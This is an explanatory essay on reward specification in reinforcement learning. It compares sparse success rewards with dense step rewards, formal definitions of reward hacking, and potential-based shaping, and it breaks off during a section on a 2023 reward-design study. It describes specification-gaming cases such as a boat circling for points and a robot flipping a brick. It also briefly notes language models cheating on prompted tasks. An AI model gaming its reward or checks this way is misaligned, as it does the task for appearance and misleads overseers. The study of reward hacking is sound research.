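# Whether Sparse Outcome Rewards Specify a Task More Faithfully Than Dense Rewards

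## What it means for a reward to specify a task faithfully

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. The designer can reward only final success, such as a won game or a correct answer, or also reward steps along the way. Researchers call a reward sparse if it comes only at rare events and dense if it varies at most steps. They disagree about which conveys a task better. Some argue that a success-only reward captures exactly what the designer wants and leaves the system nothing else to exploit. Others argue that it doesn't constrain how the system succeeds and rewards anything that gets past the final check. The dispute began with games and robots and now extends to language models such as DeepSeek-R1, and the two sides often use the same words for different things.

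### The basic terms

The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game of chess, a drive across town or an answer to a maths question. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each possible action in each state. Training changes the policy so that the agent earns more reward.

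What counts is the total over an episode, the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. All rewards count equally when γ = 1, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones when γ is below 1. Because most tasks involve chance, researchers compare policies by their expected return, the average over many episodes, written J(π) for a policy π. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and a task may have several optimal policies.

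Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A reward function that meets this condition is called a Markov reward.

### Winning, or also capturing pieces

Suppose an agent is learning chess. The obvious reward is 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, Knox points out that this reward is attractive because, with no discounting, the return of a game is 1 or 0, so the expected return of a policy is its probability of winning. This makes the expected return easy to interpret.

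However, a beginner who loses every game always scores zero and gets no hint about which moves were less bad, so the designer may want to add a point for each captured piece. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) adopts a distinction from earlier work between using reward to define the task and using it as "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task efficiently. The points for captures are bread crumbs, but the return adds them to the point for winning without distinguishing the two. With one point for a win and one for each capture, a lost game with nine captures returns 9 and a won game with three captures returns 4. An agent that maximises this reward may well learn to capture pieces at the expense of winning.

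Textbooks advise rewarding outcomes, which Knox puts as "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." He quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's rule that a performance measure should follow what one wants to happen in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. He adds that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give nearly the same advice and would put knowledge about good play into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of how promising each state is.

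Even the plain chess reward leaves the discount factor γ unstated, and any γ below 1 favors faster wins, whether or not the designer intended that. With γ = 0.99, a policy that wins 60 percent of its games, always on its fortieth move, has an expected return of about 0.41. A better player that wins 80 percent, always on its eightieth move, has an expected return of about 0.36.

### Four distinctions

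The win-only chess reward comes at the end of the game, depends only on the result, is computed by a fixed rule, and (discounting aside) measures exactly what the designer cares about. People arguing about "sparse rewards" tend to treat these four properties as one.

Whether a reward is sparse or dense depends on when it arrives. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the share of all state transitions whose reward is above the base level, which is usually zero. Rewards are sparse when this share is above zero but far below one, with no set cut-off. The measure is useful for comparing tasks, but the same paper argues that sparsity alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is. In Knox's gridworld, an agent walks from cell to cell towards a goal and receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches it, so the return is the negative of the travel time. This reward should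 be classed as sparse, even though the agent receives it at every step, because it is always the same and so gives no feedback along the way.

Language-model research has moved "dense" and "sparse" further from their original meanings. *T1* (2026), on training agents to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, uses "dense" for a reward that counts how many of a task's checks the agent satisfies, as opposed to a binary reward for solving the whole task. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) has a model restore the order of a document's parts and compares partial credit for a partly correct order ("dense") with 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise ("sparse"). The two rewards did about equally well on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, but exact matching did much worse on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, perhaps because successes were so rare that training became unstable. This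 comparison is relevant to how finely to grade results, but not to whether to reward steps, because partial credit for a finished answer still comes once, at the end, and ignores how the model got there.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward depends on the intermediate steps, such as each move towards the goal or each line of a proof. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that checking only the final answer cannot distinguish rigorous deduction from a lucky guess with made-up reasoning.

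Rewards also differ in what computes them. A rule-based reward comes from a fixed program, such as one that compares an answer with the known solution or runs a test suite (a set of automatic checks on software). A learned reward model is a neural network that predicts how good an output or a step is, often after training on people's choices between pairs of answers. Wang and colleagues class both as proxies, because both reduce what people want to something a machine can score.

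A reward can measure what the designer cares about (a true metric) or something that usually goes with it (a proxy). *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The true aim is a short total commute. Average vehicle speed is a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving.

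| Reward | When | Depends on | Computed by | Relation to the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for winning at chess, undiscounted | sparse | outcome | rule | true metric |
| Minus the energy used each second, for an owner who wants to use less energy | dense | process | rule | true metric |
| Average traffic speed at each step, for a planner who wants short commutes | dense | process | rule | proxy |
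| 1 if a program passes its test suite, for a user who wants working software | sparse | outcome | rule | proxy |
| 1 at the end of a drive if the car never broke the speed limit, for a passenger who wants to be safe | sparse | process | rule | proxy |
| A network's score for each step of a solution, for a teacher who wants sound reasoning | dense | process | learned | proxy |
| A spam filter's score for a finished message, for a tester who wants to fool that filter | sparse | outcome | learned | true metric |

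The "for a…" clauses in the table matter because whether a reward is a proxy depends on whose goal is in question. The test suite, for example, is a true metric for a contractor whose only obligation is to pass it. A reward that depends only on the final result can hardly be given before that result exists, so outcome rewards are nearly always sparse. But a sparse reward need not be an outcome reward, as the speed-limit row shows. Neither the timing of a reward nor whether a program or a network computes it determines whether it is a proxy.

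### Three strengths of faithfulness

A reward specifies a task faithfully if it ranks behaviours in the order the designer actually intends. This definition leaves open which behaviours must be ranked correctly, and three answers are in use.

A reward is faithful at the optimum if the policies with the highest expected return are the ones the designer wants. Abel and colleagues study a permissive version of this, in which the designer names a set of acceptable policies and the reward must give each of them a higher expected return than any policy outside the set. They also explain why naming only the best behaviour is an incomplete description of a task. In a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't settle whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still, though most people would say it is.

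By a stronger standard, a reward is faithful in ranking if it puts all policies, including the bad ones, in the intended order. This matters in practice because training passes through bad policies and may never reach the best one. Everybody would rank a car that stays parked above one that drives well until it crashes halfway, so Knox's check compares the returns of these two drives. If a reward gives +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash, a car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes gets a return of 3, while the parked car gets 0. Knox and four co-authors applied the check to the nine published driving rewards to which it could be applied, and seven of them gave the higher return to the crash.

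The rewards in that example are dense, but Knox has another in which only the result of the drive matters. Success returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which ranks the three results correctly. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, though a sensible person would rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. In fact, any policy that crashes in fewer than one drive in six and otherwise succeeds ranks above staying parked. An outcome reward can therefore rank results correctly and still misrank policies, because a policy can lead to different results on different drives, and the sizes of the rewards determine how much risk of a crash is acceptable.

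Finally, a reward is faithful in training if the policy that training produces behaves as intended. This depends on the learning algorithm, the starting policy and the training tasks as well as the reward. It is also what designers mostly look at. Of 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners in a survey that Knox reports, 92 percent had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error, repeatedly training a policy, looking at its behaviour and adjusting the reward. Knox also reports that reward functions which did best in one learning set-up could be suboptimal in another, so a reward tuned this way may be fitted to one algorithm.

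A reward that is faithful in ranking is also faithful at the optimum, because a correct ranking puts the right policies at the top. Neither kind of faithfulness guarantees that training will produce the right policy, since an agent may settle on a mediocre one or learn a goal that matched the reward only on the training tasks. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on an online forum, distinguishes scoring highly on a flawed training reward from cheating on a task that a user sets in the prompt, both of which are called reward hacking. According to the post, the cheating can arise even after training in which every outcome label was correct. A badly flawed reward can also yield decent behaviour if the agent never comes across the flaw.

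Markov rewards, whether sparse or dense, also cannot express some tasks. Abel and colleagues prove that such tasks exist whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of whole courses of action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal, then left and right are both optimal actions in every state, so a policy that goes left in some states and right in others is also optimal, even though it violates the task. A check of the entire record at the end of the episode could detect the violation. It would be a sparse process reward that, unlike a Markov reward, depends on earlier steps.

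### Hackable pairs

Reward hacking means earning more of the specified reward while doing worse at the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition that works directly on rankings. Let R₁ and R₂ be two reward functions, with expected returns J₁ and J₂, and let Π be a set of policies in some environment. The pair is hackable relative to Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

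J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that going from π to π′ is an improvement under one reward and a setback under the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Two policies can tie under one reward and differ under the other without making the pair hackable.

Skalse and colleagues discuss three policies, A, B and C. The true reward ranks A above B and B above C, while the proxy ranks B and C equally. For example, a courier robot could deliver the parcel intact under A, leave it safely at the depot under B, and set out but smash it near the customer's door under C. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

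| Policy | True value | 1 for intact delivery | Points for distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delivers | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| B: leaves the parcel at the depot | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C: smashes it near the door | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| X: acts as A with probability 0.3, otherwise as C | 3 | 0.3 | 4.3 |

Among A, B and C, the distance reward ranks A highest, so it is faithful at the optimum. But it also ranks the smashed parcel above the safe one, and that reversal makes it hackable. The success-only reward reverses none of the designer's preferences. It ties B and C, which the designer would not, but a tie is harmless under the definition. So far, the textbooks' advice looks sound.

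The success-only reward ranks policy X above B (0.3 against 0), but the designer values B more (4 against 3). This reversal occurs whenever X's chance of intact delivery is between zero and 40 percent. The reward scores both kinds of failure the same, so it gives a higher score to risking the worse one for any chance of success. If the robot is too clumsy to deliver intact more often than X does, X is the optimal policy under the success-only reward, and the reward is no longer faithful even at the optimum.

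The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking an action in a state times the expected (discounted) number of times the policy does so. The visit counts that stochastic policies can produce fill a continuous region, and if two non-trivial rewards never put any two policies in opposite orders across such a region, they must rank all policies identically. The result still holds when the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones, since those sets also contain a continuous region.

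When the set of policies is finite, every true reward has some non-trivial proxy that ranks the policies differently but is still unhackable. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, which its owner values equally. A reward for only the attic and the bedroom is safe, but a reward for only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, a designer can leave things out of the reward if, taken together, they matter no more than any single thing she includes.

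The theorem shows that a non-constant proxy which departs from the designer's ranking must reverse some comparison once randomised policies are included. This holds for sparse and dense proxies alike, so it does not favour either. The theorem does not show that training will find the reversal, or that the reversal is large. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts harmless policies that score badly on the proxy but very well by the true standard, and Skalse and colleagues themselves describe it as arguably too strict. Wang and colleagues summarise the definition as the case where optimising the proxy lowers true performance, which is a stronger condition than the existence of a reversed pair.

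Laidlaw and colleagues object that almost no useful proxy could meet such a standard. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. Hacking occurs when the policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as the less strict of the two. Under it, a mediocre result does not count as hacking, but the clumsy courier's behavior still does if the base policy usually leaves the parcel at the depot and only occasionally sets out.

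However, a proxy reward can correlate with the true reward at the start and still lead to reward hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured this correlation in four environments and found it negative in only one, yet reward hacking occurred even where it was clearly positive. This is why Laidlaw and colleagues require the correlation for something to count as a proxy, but judge hacking by what happens after optimisation.

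### The two theses

The argument for success-only rewards is that, when the designer wants a result and can recognise it, a reward for that result alone is faithful at the optimum, because the policy with the highest expected return is the one most likely to succeed. By the same argument, each added reward for a step introduces a quantity that she does not want for its own sake, and so a new possible reversal. An agent trained with a success-only reward therefore has fewer ways to score without succeeding.

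The case against sparse rewards starts with ties: a success-only reward gives the same value to all policies that pass the check equally often, whatever they do along the way or when they fail. If the designer cares about either, the reward is not faithful in ranking. If the check also accepts outputs that do not do the task, some optimal policies are ones the designer would reject, and the reward is not faithful at the optimum. Which of the tied policies the agent ends up with depends on what is easiest to learn.

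The favourable and unfavourable views of a sparse outcome reward can both be right, because the reward can be more faithful than a version with extra terms and still fall short of the designer's full intention. In chess, a reward for winning captures nearly everything the designer intends, since the rules already exclude illegal moves and few designers mind how the agent wins. A reward for passing a test suite can miss much more of what the designer wants from a program. Skalse and colleagues argue that if the true reward includes everything people value, any reward for a narrow task is a hackable proxy for it, however exactly it measures the task. The two views conflict directly only about training, where it matters whether an agent first finds a way to collect step rewards without finishing the task or a way to pass the final check without doing the work. No theorem about how rewards rank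 policies can establish which comes first, and the answer probably differs between a robot arm and a language model.

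## How added rewards change a task, and when they do not

Written out in steps, the argument for rewarding only success is this:

1. Rewards for intermediate steps are proxies.
2. An optimiser exploits the gaps between a proxy and the real aim.
3. A reward for final success has no such gap.
4. So a reward for final success specifies the task more faithfully than one that also rewards steps.

The third premise concerns the quality of the final check, which can fail for reasons unrelated to steps. We will assume for now that the check is perfect. The first two premises then amount to the claim that adding rewards for progress to a sound success reward encourages the agent to collect the added rewards and neglect the task. Three well-known experiments seem to support this claim.

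### A bicycle, a boat and a Lego brick

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent had to learn both at once, and while it kept falling over it would hardly ever reach the goal by chance, so in their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal. They did not penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

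Eighteen years later, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a similar loop in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say that the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

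In a third case, from robotics, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. Their reward has terms for reaching the first brick, grasping it and stacking it, and two distance terms that guide the hand to the first brick and then the first brick to the second. The grasping term checks that the first brick is high enough above the table that the arm must have lifted it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes how a height reward went wrong in this task. The agent was rewarded for the height of the red brick's underside when the agent was not touching the brick. It flipped the red brick over so that the underside was on top, and never learned the difficult manoeuvre of picking the brick up and placing it on the blue one.

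Krakovna and colleagues call the reward in the boat-racing example a shaping reward, meaning one added to make learning easier, and say that it changed the optimal policy. In Clark and Amodei's own account, however, the points were the entire reward, so there was no sound reward for finishing that they could have distorted. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing, and the agent could collect it many times per race.

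The brick is also doubtful evidence against step rewards. Krakovna and colleagues use it to show how hard it is to describe a final outcome. A fuller description would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the underside to line up with the top of the blue brick. Flipping the brick would still have earned the reward if the arm had been rewarded for the underside's height only once, at the end of each episode. That leaves the bicycle as the only clear case in which a reward for progress led the agent away from the goal.

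All three agents exploited a gap, as the second premise predicts, but three famous failures can't show how often this happens. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such examples by 2020, but a collection of failures doesn't include the proxies that worked, and Clark and Amodei remark that imperfect proxies often work well. Krakovna and colleagues argue that slight errors in the reward matter more as learning algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss.

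The second premise is therefore too strong. An optimiser exploits a gap if the exploit earns more reward than the task does and if training finds it. A very small example shows how to calculate whether the exploit earns more.

### A corridor with a bonus for progress

An agent stands in a corridor, five steps from a goal. At each step it can move forward or back, and the discount factor is 0.99. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. If this is the only reward, walking straight to the goal gives a return of 10 × 0.99⁴, or about 9.6, because the reward comes on the fifth step. An agent that never reaches the goal gets 0.

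Now the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the agent closer. As with the bicycle, she charges nothing for stepping back. Going straight to the goal returns

(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) + 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9 + 9.6 = 14.5.

An agent that steps forward and back forever collects 1 on every second step, which gives

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3.

Pacing back and forth yields more than three times the return of completing the task. By its 33rd step, the pacing agent has collected more reward than the direct route yields in total. An agent that completes the task can also increase its return, from 14.5 to 15.2, by taking one step forward and one step back before setting off.

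The designer could try to fix this by increasing the reward for reaching the goal. That reward would have to be almost 49 before going straight to the goal became optimal, or almost 499 with a discount factor of 0.999. Without discounting, no fixed reward is enough. In an example from Klassen's slides, each step has a reward of -1, a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. One step forward and one step back give a net reward of 1, so an agent that repeats them often enough can collect more than any fixed goal reward.

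She could also shrink the bonus. If each step closer earns 0.2, going straight to the goal returns about 10.6, more than any amount of pacing, so the optimal policy is again the right one. But pacing forever still returns about 10, while an agent that stands still for 20 steps and then walks to the goal gets only about 8.7. Under the original reward, the late arrival returns 7.9 and pacing returns nothing. The reward with the small bonus is therefore faithful at the optimum but unfaithful in ranking. If training stops early or never finds the direct route, the agent could still end up pacing.

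### Charging for the way back

The bicycle and the corridor have the same fault. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as rewarding an agent for entering an area without penalising it for leaving, so the agent can collect more reward by entering the same area many times. The natural fix is to subtract as much reward when the agent goes back as it received for going forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method, potential-based shaping, and proved that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

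The designer first assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s. This number is the state's potential, and it usually expresses how promising she thinks the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the original reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent earns a bonus for moving to a more promising state and a penalty for moving to a less promising one. The potential works like height on a mountain walk, where the walker's net gain depends only on where she starts and stops, however much she climbs and descends on the way.

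The proof consists of writing out the sum. Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards add this to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contributes −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. In the same way, γ²Φ(s₂) from the second bracket cancels −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on down the line. After n steps only the two ends of the sum survive:

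γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the agent carries on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero, so the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount: J′(π) = J(π) − Φ(s₀), where J is the original expected return and J′ is the shaped one. (If the starting state varies, Φ(s₀) becomes an average over starting states.) The same policies therefore have the highest expected return with or without shaping.

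In the corridor, let the potential of a state be minus its distance from the goal, so that it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward then earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and stepping back earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95. On the direct route, the five shaping rewards are 1.04, 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, and their discounted sum is exactly 5. For the agent that paces forever, the shaping rewards alternate between 1.04 and −0.95. Their discounted sum is (1.04 − 0.99 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.99²), which is also exactly 5, so the two returns differ only by the goal reward.

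| Reward | Straight to the goal | Forward and back forever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 9.6 | 0 |
| Goal, plus 1 for each step closer | 14.5 | 50.3 |
| Goal, plus potential-based shaping | 14.6 | 5.0 |

An agent that never moves also gets 5. Standing still at the start earns 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05 per step, and the discounted sum of 0.05 per step forever is 5. Every other behaviour receives the same total, so the added reward does not favour standing still.

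The same method fixes the chess reward that gave one point for a win and one for each captured piece. The potential is the number of pieces the agent has captured, and it drops to zero when the game ends. Without discounting, each capture still earns a point immediately, which gives a beginner feedback, but the last move subtracts all the points earned from captures. A lost game with nine captures then returns 9 − 9 = 0, and a won game with three captures returns 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the win again scores higher than the loss.

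Klassen's slides give another proof of the result, which helps explain how shaping affects learning. Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and behaves optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The change is the same for every action in a given state, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the same change applies to the values of every policy, so a policy that was nearly optimal before shaping falls short of optimal by the same margin afterwards.

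It also follows that an agent whose estimates all start at zero in the shaped task is equivalent to an agent whose estimates start at Φ in the original task. Shaping is thus close to Sutton and Barto's advice to adjust the initial estimates and leave the reward alone. Initial estimates affect how fast an agent learns, and further experience can correct them.

### When other additions are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that potential-based shaping is the only kind of addition that is safe in every possible environment. Any other addition may make the agent prefer a worse policy, but a designer who knows how her environment behaves may have other safe choices. If the corridor had a one-way floor on which the agent could only advance or wait, the original bonus of 1 per step closer would do no harm, because the agent could never walk back to earn it again. In the ordinary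 corridor, the bonus of 0.2 does not change the optimal policy, although it is not potential-based. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, show how a designer can use such knowledge. They took a chain of 60 states with the goal at one end and a penalty of 1 at each ordinary state, and asked what reward to give at subgoals placed every three states. One value that worked was −0.7. Subgoals then still carry a penalty, only a slightly smaller one, so an agent gains nothing by lingering there. They also chose a separate reward for each of the 60 states using a linear program, an optimisation method that here had access to the environment's transitions. All of the intermediate rewards were negative, which Sowerby and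 colleagues explain as a way to keep the agent from finding them more attractive than the goal.

### Episodes that end

The proof dropped the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) because it shrinks to zero if the episode never ends. But most training episodes end, so the term stays in the return. Unlike Φ(s₀), it depends on the agent's actions, which determine the state in which the episode ends.

Grześ gives an example with two final states. From the start, whose potential is 0, the agent can move to one state with a reward of 0 or to another with a reward of 100. The designer has carelessly given the first state a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. With discount factor γ, the agent receives 1,000γ for moving to the first state and 100 + 10γ for moving to the second. It therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, as practically every discount factor in use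 does.

An earlier proposal was to give no shaping reward on the last step. Grześ shows that this only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the final ones can have badly chosen potentials too. He instead sets the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. The two moves in his example then yield 0 and 100, as they should. The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short, and a state that ends one episode can keep its ordinary potential in another.

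Suppose that each episode in the corridor stops after 20 steps, and the designer forgets to set the last potential to zero. The pacing agent finishes five steps from the goal and receives a shaping total of about 0.9. An agent that walks to within one step of the goal and waits there receives about 4.2. The original reward gave both agents 0, so shaping has changed the ranking. The change is harmless here, and perhaps welcome, since it favours the agent that got closer. In Grześ's example, however, a nonzero last potential leads the agent to the wrong place. In the corridor, setting the last potential to zero gives both agents a total of 5, so they tie again.

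Grześ finds the same problem in games with several learners. A nonzero potential at the end of an episode can create a new Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Researchers had already proved that potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria of a game that never ends.

### What training reaches

The theorem guarantees only that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies. Two rewards that rank all policies the same way can still lead to very different results after the same amount of training.

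Sowerby and colleagues compare two rewards for reaching a goal. One gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing on the way, and the other gives −1 for every step until the agent arrives. They cite a 1993 analysis by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimates of Q after every step. When all the estimates start at zero, the time needed to learn good behaviour from the goal reward can grow exponentially with the number of states. With the step penalty, it grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Under the goal reward, the estimates stay at zero until the agent first finds the goal, so it wanders at random. Under the penalty, the actions it tries begin to look worse than those it hasn't tried, so it explores more systematically. Sowerby and colleagues reproduced the difference on their chain of 60 states.

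A reward given only at the goal and a penalty of 1 per step rank all policies identically, and potential-based shaping turns the first into the second. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, the goal reward is 19 (multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies), and the potential is 20 everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0. After shaping, the reward is 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1 for each ordinary step and 19 − 20 = −1 for the last. Shaping can therefore make a hopeless learning problem manageable without changing the task.

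Shaping can also fail to help when an algorithm evaluates each action by the total return of the whole episode. If the final potential is zero, shaping adds the same number to the total of every episode from a given start, so the algorithm learns nothing new from it. In the corridor, shaping raises the total return from 0 to 5 for the idle agent, the pacing agent and the one that nearly arrives, so the totals still don't show that one of them came closer.

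To give such a learner a hint, the designer must make the reward depend on the agent's final distance from the goal. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied such a reward in *Keeping Your Distance*. It is 1 if the agent ends up close enough to the goal, and otherwise minus the remaining distance. Ending at the goal still earns the highest reward, so in that sense the best outcome has not changed. But when they trained an agent in a maze with PPO, a widely used algorithm, it learned to run into a corridor at the top of the maze and did not reach the goal in any of five runs. To get out of this dead end, it would have had to move away from the goal first, and every small change in that direction lowered its reward.

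People who warn against dense rewards have this kind of failure in mind. But Trott and colleagues also produced it on a small curved track with a reward that is sparse by the usual definition. The agent received it only once, at the end of the episode, based on where it stood after five steps. The partial credit for ending up near the goal trapped the agent. Plain success rewards did little better in the maze, since hindsight experience replay, one method for learning from them, reached the goal in only one run out of five.

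Trott and colleagues kept the agent from getting stuck in dead ends by training it on pairs of attempts with the same start and goal. The reward penalizes each attempt for ending far from the goal, but ending far from where the other attempt ended offsets part of that penalty. If both attempts end in the same dead end, neither gets the offset, so the dead end stops being attractive. Once the agent learns to reach the goal, the adjusted reward becomes the plain success reward again. The agent found the goal in all five training runs.

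### Whether density is to blame

Potential-based shaping shows that density alone does not make a reward unfaithful. The shaped corridor reward gives feedback all the way along, yet it ranks every policy exactly as the success-only reward does, so the two are an unhackable pair in Skalse and colleagues' sense. The first premise therefore needs a qualification. A reward for a step is a risky proxy only if the agent can change the total it collects from such rewards, because it cannot exploit a total that is the same whatever it does.

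In the undiscounted case, this gives the designer a simple test, which is to add up the extra rewards the agent would collect by leaving a state and returning to it. If some round trip has a positive sum, an agent may prefer repeating it to finishing the task. The circling bicycle, the corridor with its bonus of 1 and the targets in CoastRunners all fail this test. A potential would not have fixed the CoastRunners reward, though, because the points for targets would have cancelled out over a race and finishing earned no reward, so the boat would have had no reason to do anything.

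Some suspicion of dense rewards is still justified. Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, giving every state its own reward between −1 and 1. Only about 5,000, or 0.05 percent, had the intended policy as their optimum. No designer picks rewards at random, and matching the intended action in every state is a demanding criterion, so we can infer little from the figure about how often careful people go wrong. But it does illustrate that a designer who sets a separate reward for each state has many chances to make a mistake. A success-only reward has fewer numbers to set. Potential-based shaping removes most of this risk for the optimal policy, because any bounded potential leaves that policy unchanged as long as the potential is zero where episodes end. A poorly chosen potential can still slow learning.

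The ideal potential Φ(s) is the return that an optimal agent would get from s. Klassen notes that every state in the shaped task then has an optimal value of zero, which makes learning easy. In the corridor, each step towards the goal would earn exactly 0 and each step away would earn a negative reward, so the agent could find the best route by looking one step ahead. A designer who could compute this potential would already have solved the task, so in practice she has to approximate it. For a grid in which a move goes as intended 80 percent of the time, Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate roughly how many steps remain, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

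The theorem applies to whatever reward the designer starts from, so shaping preserves that reward's faults. If the success check accepts a flipped brick as a stacked one, the shaped reward will favour flipping as strongly as the original did. If a crash and a late arrival both score zero, no potential can separate them. A designer also cannot use potentials to discourage something she dislikes for its own sake. Suppose she wants a delivery robot not to speed, and gives fast driving a low potential. The robot loses reward when it accelerates and regains it, allowing for the discount, when it slows down, so speeding carries no net penalty over the whole trip. To discourage speeding, she has to add a penalty that does not cancel and that is meant to change which policy is optimal. Such a penalty is also a dense reward, and leaving it out to keep the reward sparse would make the specification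 less faithful.

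## Sparse and dense rewards compared in control and robotics

Designers change a reward either because it specifies the wrong behavior or because the agent isn't learning from it. The survey of 24 practitioners that Knox cites, from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), suggests that the second reason is more common. Thirteen respondents had changed their latest reward because the agent's performance stalled at an unsatisfactory level, while seven had changed it because the agent exploited a loophole. Experiments that compare sparse and dense rewards usually measure only how well the trained agent behaves, so one reward may do better because it describes the task better or because the agent learns better from it.

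### Thirty people and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues also ran an experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations. They recruited 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly PhD students and advanced undergraduates, from four US research universities. Each had an hour to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. Eating works only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it keeps the agent fed for one step. At each step, the agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again. The goal is for the agent to be fed for as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible.

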